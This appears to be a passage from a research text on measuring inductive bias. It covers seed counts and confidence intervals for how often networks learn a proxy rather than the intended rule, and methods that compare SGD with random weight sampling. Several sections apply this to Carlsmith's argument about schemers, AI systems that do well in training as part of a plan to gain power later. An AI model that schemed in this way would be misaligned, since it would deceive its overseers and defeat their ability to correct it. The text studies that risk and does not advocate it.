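If the proxy wins in 15 of 20 runs, the Wilson interval for its win rate is 53% to 89%. The proxy probably wins more than half the time, but the margin could be narrow or wide. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when all or nearly all runs have the same outcome. For 20 of 20 runs, it gives 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies there is no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval gives 84% to 100%.

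When no run learns a rule, an upper bound on the rule's frequency is more useful than the observed frequency of zero. If the true frequency were 3%, the chance of seeing no cases in 100 runs would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 3% for 100 runs, and about 3 ÷ n for n runs.

Krishnamachari suggests at least 10 seeds for experiments in general and considers 30 comfortable, but these numbers give only a rough estimate of a frequency. The 95% confidence interval is 24% to 76% for 5 of 10 runs and 33% to 67% for 15 of 30. Estimating a frequency near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs, and estimating it to within 5 takes nearly 400.

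Comparing two conditions takes more runs. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level. The last two columns give the total time for both conditions on one graphics processor, first at 40 minutes per run, as in the 100-seed maze experiment, and then at 40 hours per run, the time a run took before the experiment's designers simplified the mazes.

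| True frequencies | Runs per condition | At 40 minutes per run | At 40 hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 39 | 2 days | 130 days |
| 60% and 80% | 82 | 5 days | 9 months |
| 70% and 80% | 294 | 16 days | 2.7 years |
| 80% and 85% | 906 | 50 days | 8.3 years |

A designer should therefore decide what size of difference would matter before choosing a task. If it is five percentage points, only a task on which agents train in minutes is realistic. Experiments in a large simulated environment can still show that agents usually learn the proxy, but not that a new training method makes this slightly less common. Detecting a change from 80% to 85% takes 906 runs per condition. Near the break-even setting, where about half of runs learn the proxy, detecting an equally large change in odds would take about 520.

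Counting lets the designer calculate these numbers without a pilot study, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which can't exceed 0.25. An average score has no such limit, so its variance has to be estimated from runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three runs gave an estimated standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. If the true value were 4.4, detecting a 6.3-point difference would take about 11 runs per condition, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40.

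Using the same seeds in both conditions can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose 60 of 100 networks learn the proxy with SGD and 50 of 100 with Adam. Treated as separate groups, these counts are compatible with no difference (p = 0.16). But if the two conditions share initial weights and data order, the designer can compare outcomes seed by seed. If 12 seeds led to the proxy with SGD and the intended rule with Adam, and only 2 did the reverse, the evidence for a difference is much stronger (p = 0.01). This works only if a seed tends to give the same outcome in both conditions, and small changes in training may remove that correlation.

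*Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) proposes using measurements from early in training, such as the validation loss a third of the way through, to remove some of the random variation from the final scores. This will probably help less with underspecified tasks, where the loss on ordinary data is often a poor predictor of which rule a network will follow. Early answers on the disambiguating test might predict this better, as long as the designer doesn't use them to decide when to stop training.

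## Comparing the count with random sampling of weights

A count shows how often training ends at each rule, but not whether SGD itself favours one. The sampling baseline is how often each rule appears among random weights that fit the data. Comparing the count with this baseline shows how far SGD shifts the outcome.

### The two probabilities

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, define the baseline and its counterpart for trained networks for a single function f and a training set S. They start from a prior, which is the probability distribution that supplies the random weights. P(f) is the probability that a network with weights from the prior computes f, and P(S) is the probability that such a network fits S. If f fits the training set,

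P_B(f | S) = P(f) ÷ P(S)

and otherwise P_B is zero. This is Bayes' rule, hence the B. P(S) is the same for every function. If one fitting function is ten times as common as another among untrained networks, it is therefore still ten times as common once the data have ruled out the functions that don't fit.

P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that a network computes f after SGD has trained it from random starting weights until it fits S.

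A rule in a counting experiment covers many functions, because a network can make a few mistakes on the disambiguating test and still pass the threshold. The proxy's P_B is the sum of P_B over all the functions that count as the proxy. Its P_SGD, which the selection frequency estimates, is the sum of P_SGD over the same functions.

### Why arguments about learned goals depend on them

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether training could produce schemers, meaning AI systems that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. One reason to expect schemers is that many different goals would motivate scheming. A system with almost any strong enough long-term goal would have a reason to score well now. A goal that doesn't motivate scheming needs a more direct connection to what training rewards. If schemer-like goals take up most of the weight space that earns full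 reward, and SGD finds goals roughly in proportion to the space they take up, training will probably produce a schemer.

The second condition requires P_SGD to be close to P_B. Suppose that unintended goals take up 90% of the weight space that fits the training data, which is odds of 9 to 1. The probability of an unintended goal falls to 47% if SGD divides those odds by ten, and rises to 99% if SGD multiplies them by ten.

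A different version of the argument depends on the path that training takes. SGD may start from a system that already has some goal and move it to the nearest goal that earns full reward. Carlsmith compares this to a man with ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles of his house. The nearest restaurant is probably Chinese, unless the Chinese ones are all in the same distant neighbourhood. Early training also tends to leave a system close to the goals it rewards, which favours goals that don't motivate scheming. Carlsmith considers the number of schemer-like goals a fairly strong but not decisive reason for worry. P_B can't settle this version of the argument because it contains no information about where training starts.

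Arguments from simplicity also depend on the comparison, since the same difference in simplicity could be negligible when we count weights but decisive when we sample them at random. In a rough calculation, Carlsmith supposes that a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, so specifying one takes about 50 bits on average. At one weight per bit, a schemer with the simplest possible goal would save at most about 50 of a model's trillion weights, which Carlsmith considers very small. That is reasonable if the only benefit is that the model can use those weights for something else. But if SGD samples goals in proportion to the weight space they occupy, and each extra bit halves a goal's share, then 50 bits change the odds by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion. Carlsmith doesn't assume that SGD selects models in proportion to their simplicity.

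### Drawing weights and keeping those that fit

The most direct way to estimate P_B, called guess and check, is to draw weights from the prior and keep the network only if it fits the training set. The networks that remain are independent samples from P_B, so the share that computes the proxy is an unbiased estimate of the proxy's probability under P_B. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) collected 1,000 networks this way, counting a network as fitting if its training loss was below 0.01. It avoided SGD because SGD may favour some regions of the weights that fit the data over others.

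The four-bit task is small enough for this method. If a random network's answers to the 8 training inputs were like fair coin flips, 1 draw in 256 would fit, or about 3,900 out of a million. That is enough to estimate a share of 10% to within about one percentage point, but a rule with a share of 1 in 10,000 would probably not appear.

Random networks don't behave like coin flips, however. For a single neuron that outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄, the chance that random weights fit the training data can be calculated exactly. Suppose all four weights come from the same normal distribution centred at zero. The 8 training inputs form four pairs of opposites, and each pair sets one condition on the weights. The four conditions are independent and each holds half the time, so 1 draw in 16 fits.

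This neuron can compute only five of the 256 functions that fit the training data. One is the proxy, which it computes when w₁ is larger than the sum of the other three weights' absolute values. The others are the weighted vote in which x₁ counts twice, and three versions of that vote that reverse two of the other bits. The proxy takes up two thirds of the weight space that fits the data, and each vote takes up one twelfth. If all 256 functions were counted equally, the proxy's share would be 0.4%.

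Guess and check needs many more draws as the training set grows. If each answer is a coin flip, every extra label doubles the number of draws, so 32 labels would take about 4.3 billion draws for each network that fits. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that a 2024 study by Peleg and Hein used this method on at most 32 training examples with two classes. The number of draws also depends on the type of network. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) had to leave out ReLU units because they set so many values to zero that almost no draws fitted the data.

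### Estimates for larger training sets

In a very wide network with random weights, each output is the sum of many small contributions. The outputs on any set of inputs therefore follow a joint normal distribution, known as a Gaussian process, and similar inputs get similar outputs. A researcher can calculate this distribution from the network's design, condition it on the training labels, and sample answers to the test inputs without sampling any weights. Mingard and colleagues did this with 10,000 training images. The method is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and it is most accurate with squared error, where the labels are numerical targets of +1 and −1. The standard classification loss required a further approximation, which they think may explain why their results agreed less closely with that loss.

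Markov chain sampling works with networks of ordinary width. The program starts from weights that fit the training data and makes small random changes. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that, over a long enough run, makes the time spent in each region proportional to that region's share. One version combines gradient steps with random noise to search more efficiently. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, note that this version is correct in principle but needs an unrealistically long run. In an underspecified task, a chain that starts from a network following the proxy may never reach one that follows the intended rule. To check for this, the designer can start chains from both kinds of network. If the chains end with different shares, the estimate depends mostly on where they began.

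Density-of-states methods are designed for quantities that vary over many orders of magnitude. Pakman and colleagues used one of them, the Wang–Landau algorithm, to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy in networks with binary weights (+1 or −1). At each step, the algorithm proposes flipping a few weights and compares its current estimates for the old and new combinations. It always accepts a move to a combination with a lower estimate. Otherwise, it accepts the move with a probability equal to the old estimate divided by the new one. It then raises the estimate for the combination it ends up in, which makes it less likely to return. Once it has visited all the combinations about equally often, it switches to smaller increases, and it continues until the estimates barely change.

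For an underspecified task, the designer could replace test accuracy with the share of disambiguating inputs on which the network gives the proxy's answer. This would measure the relative shares of weight space that produce the proxy and the intended rule, even if one were a billion times rarer than the other. But with 300 or 600 training images, each of Pakman and colleagues' estimates took between 274 and 645 hours on a workstation with four or six graphics processors.

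Scherlis and Belrose estimate local volume by moving away from a trained network's weights in random directions and measuring how far they can go before its predictions change by more than a small amount. With n weights, the volume of this region is proportional to the average of rⁿ, where r is the distance in each direction. In their smallest network, which had 4,810 weights, a distance 1% longer than another adds about 6 × 10²⁰ times as much to the average. Nearly all the volume therefore lies in a few directions with large r, which a random search usually misses. To find more of them, Scherlis and Belrose use information from the Adam optimiser to search more often in directions where the network's behaviour changes slowly. This raised their estimates considerably, but they don't know how close these are to the true volumes.

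The estimated probability that random weights would land in the region around Pythia 31M, a small language model, was 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. To detect that SGD doubles the odds of a rule, the designer would need to know the exponent to within about 0.3. A local estimate also covers the region around only one network, and a rule's total share depends on how many such regions there are.

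| Method | Cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Very low for a few labels, then roughly doubles with each label | Rare rules don't appear in the sample |
| Gaussian process | Low, even with 10,000 examples | Assumes infinite width |
| Markov chain | Long runs | The chain may stay near its starting point |
| Density of states | Weeks for a small network | So far tested here only on binary weights |
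| Local volume | Low, even for a language model | Underestimates, and covers one region at a time |

### How closely SGD follows the baseline

Mingard and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits as even or odd and recorded each network's answers to 100 test images. They counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same 100 answers, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions, or about 10³⁰. In the main comparison, they trained a million networks with SGD and drew a million samples from the Gaussian process.

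The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of P_SGD and 99.96% of P_B. For individual functions, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional and recurrent networks, for clothing images and film reviews, and for several optimisers, including Adam. They conclude that most of a network's inductive bias is present in its design before any training.

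A factor of ten is large for an underspecified task, even though it is small on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude. If the baseline produced each rule half the time, a tenfold shift in the odds would mean that SGD produced one of them 91% of the time.

The two probabilities also diverged in some conditions. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, the functions found by both methods still made up 99.3% of P_B, but only 24.3% of P_SGD. The trained networks got 13.4% of the test images wrong, compared with 5.8% for the random samples. The probabilities agreed less closely when the training set was smaller. With Adam and the standard classification loss, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%, although a higher learning rate partly reversed this.

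Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement by the enormous differences in how much weight space the functions take up. More training runs are likely to end at a function whose region is vastly larger. They expect this to work only if the differences in size are large enough to outweigh whatever else affects training, and the label experiment supports that. At a break-even setting, however, the designer has deliberately made the two rules similar in size, so the explanation gives the least reason there to expect SGD to follow the baseline closely.

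### Width, depth and the amount of data

Later studies test the volume hypothesis, the claim that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that don't. If it is true, networks can generalise well even if SGD has no bias towards such weights.

Alexander and colleagues prove that the answer can depend on a network's shape. They study matrix factorization, where a product of weight matrices has to recover an unknown matrix from a limited set of measurements. In the simplest case, each measurement reveals one entry. As the weight matrices get wider, the entries of a random product become independent, so the known entries give no information about the others. Guess and check then does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. Gradient descent from small starting weights provably finds the right matrix in some of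 these cases.

Making the product deeper has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is usually close to a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind. If the unknown matrix also has rank one, most random products that fit the measurements are close to it. Alexander and colleagues prove that the chance of failure shrinks in proportion to one over the depth. They confirmed both patterns with 5 by 5 matrices.

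The result on width seems to conflict with that of Mingard and colleagues, whose method assumes infinite width. The results probably differ because a very wide network still gives similar outputs for similar images, so its outputs on the training images constrain its outputs on new ones. That connection disappears in the factorization task. Alexander and colleagues also keep the loss tolerance fixed as the width grows, and say that a small enough tolerance might let guess and check succeed at any width.

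Pakman and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed because they used different amounts of training data. Peleg and Hein found that random sampling generalised worse than SGD, while E. Yang and colleagues, using much more data, found that random sampling often did as well or better. Pakman and colleagues tested training set sizes between these, with two image datasets and three network designs. The table averages their results over the six combinations. Both kinds of gradient training used Adam, one on small batches and the other on the full dataset.

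| Training images | Accuracy of random sampling | Advantage of small batches | Advantage of full batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31.1% | 23.2 points | 26.8 points |
| 300 | 65.2% | 10.2 points | 13.6 points |
| 600 | 71.0% | 8.5 points | 10.7 points |

The advantage of gradient training was smaller at 600 images than at 30 in all six combinations. The trend between 300 and 600 is less clear, because the advantage of small batches grew slightly in three of them. The experiments stop at 600 images, where a substantial gap remains.

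Scherlis and Belrose trained an image network to fit its training data while doing badly on a separate set of images. By the end of training, it had a smaller local volume than a normally trained network, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But they consider the strict version of the hypothesis, in which training samples exactly from P_B, "likely false" for real networks. One reason is that training pulls weights together faster in directions where the loss curves steeply, which distorts the probabilities within each region. They find it more plausible that SGD chooses between regions in proportion to their size. They also suggest that Adam may partly cancel simple functions' advantage of taking up more weight space, so the baseline may describe Adam less well than SGD.

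These results all concern ordinary generalization, where the test data resemble the training data. Two methods with equal accuracy on such data can still choose differently between the proxy and the intended rule. In that setting, more data brings random sampling closer to SGD by ruling out most of the functions that generalize badly. But when λ = 1, no amount of data rules out the proxy, so there is little reason to expect more data to bring the two methods' choices closer together.

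### Measuring over-selection with an odds ratio

Suppose a designer trains 1,000 networks with SGD and collects 1,000 more by guess and check, all on the same training set, and each network learns either the proxy goal or the intended goal.

| Method | Proxy | Intended | Odds of the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 820 | 180 | 4.56 to 1 |
| Guess and check | 700 | 300 | 2.33 to 1 |

The odds ratio is 4.56 ÷ 2.33, or about 1.95, so SGD nearly doubles the odds of the proxy. To get a 95% interval, the designer takes the logarithm of the ratio and calculates its standard error from the four counts:

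√(1/820 + 1/180 + 1/700 + 1/300) ≈ 0.107

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives an interval of about 1.6 to 2.4. The smallest counts contribute most to the standard error, so the ratio is imprecise when one rule is rare under either method.

A difference in percentage points would be harder to compare across tasks. The 12-point difference here represents doubled odds, but doubling the odds of a rule at 98% would raise it only to 99%. The ratio leaves out third solutions, so the designer still has to report those separately.

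Swapping which rule counts as the proxy changes the ratio from 1.95 to 0.51. As with selection frequencies, one ratio therefore can't support a general claim about proxies.

### Settings that can create a gap

An odds ratio of 1.95 may come from how the designer set up the comparison. The single neuron from the four-bit task shows how much that setup can matter. It can't compute the intended rule, so the choice is between the proxy and the four votes. The gradient descent rows assume small starting weights, much smaller steps and updates on the full training set.

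| Method | Settings | Share that copy x₁ exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Normally distributed weights, perfect accuracy | 67% |
| Guess and check | Weights spread evenly between −1 and 1, perfect accuracy | 50% |
| Guess and check | Normally distributed weights, very low loss | Close to 100% |
| Gradient descent | Stops at perfect accuracy | About 52% |
| Gradient descent | Continues to a very low loss | Close to 100% |

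The second row differs from the first only in the prior. Weights spread evenly over a cube are more likely to include several large values at once, which favours the votes. Mingard and colleagues report that reasonable changes to the prior made little difference in earlier work on ReLU networks, but a designer can't assume this for a new task.

Loss tolerance matters because a very low loss requires a large margin on every training input. Large weights are rare under a normal prior, so the most likely way to get large margins everywhere is with one large weight on x₁ and small weights on the other bits.

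Stopping time has a similar effect on gradient descent. At first, the margins on the four pairs of inputs rise at nearly the same speed, so they keep their initial differences. When the last margin becomes positive, another may still be large enough to make the neuron compute a vote. With further training, the larger margins grow more slowly and the smaller ones catch up, until the neuron relies almost entirely on x₁.

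When the first row is compared with the last, gradient descent appears to strongly over-select the proxy. Comparing the first row with the fourth gives an odds ratio of about 0.54, which looks like under-selection, even though the network, data and rules are the same in both comparisons.

Published studies have disagreed for reasons like these. A 2022 study by Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check generalised about as well as gradient descent. According to Pakman and colleagues, Peleg and Hein attribute that finding to how the earlier study initialised the weights and normalised the loss.

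A fairer comparison uses the same distribution for the prior and the starting weights, and the same criterion for fitting the data. That may not be enough, because weights usually grow during training and can reach sizes that the prior almost never produces. The designer can therefore repeat the estimate with several priors and loss tolerances, and record each trained network's answers when it first reaches perfect accuracy and again at several lower losses. If the odds ratio stays near 2 throughout, a bias in SGD itself is the more likely explanation.

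### From an odds ratio to a claim about goals

Even a reliable odds ratio from one task doesn't show how to correct an argument about other tasks. In the invented experiment, SGD might double the odds of the proxy whatever its share of weight space. Or it might raise the baseline odds to some power, which would exaggerate any existing difference. A power of about 1.8 also turns 2.33 into 4.56, but the two rules predict very different odds on other tasks.

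| Baseline odds of the proxy | If SGD doubles the odds | If SGD raises them to the power 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 2.33 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 2,000 to 1 | 250,000 to 1 |

To tell whether the SGD odds are a fixed multiple of the baseline odds or a power of them, the designer can measure both probabilities at several complexity settings and plot the logarithm of the SGD odds against the logarithm of the baseline odds. A fixed multiple gives a line with a slope of 1 that misses the origin, while a power gives a line through the origin whose slope is the exponent.

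For arguments about weight space, the slope could matter far more than the multiplier. Carlsmith's 50-bit difference gives baseline odds of about a quadrillion to one against the more complex goal, and doubling or halving those odds makes no practical difference. If SGD raised them to the power 0.1, they would fall to 32 to 1, and the more complex goal would appear in about 3% of training runs.
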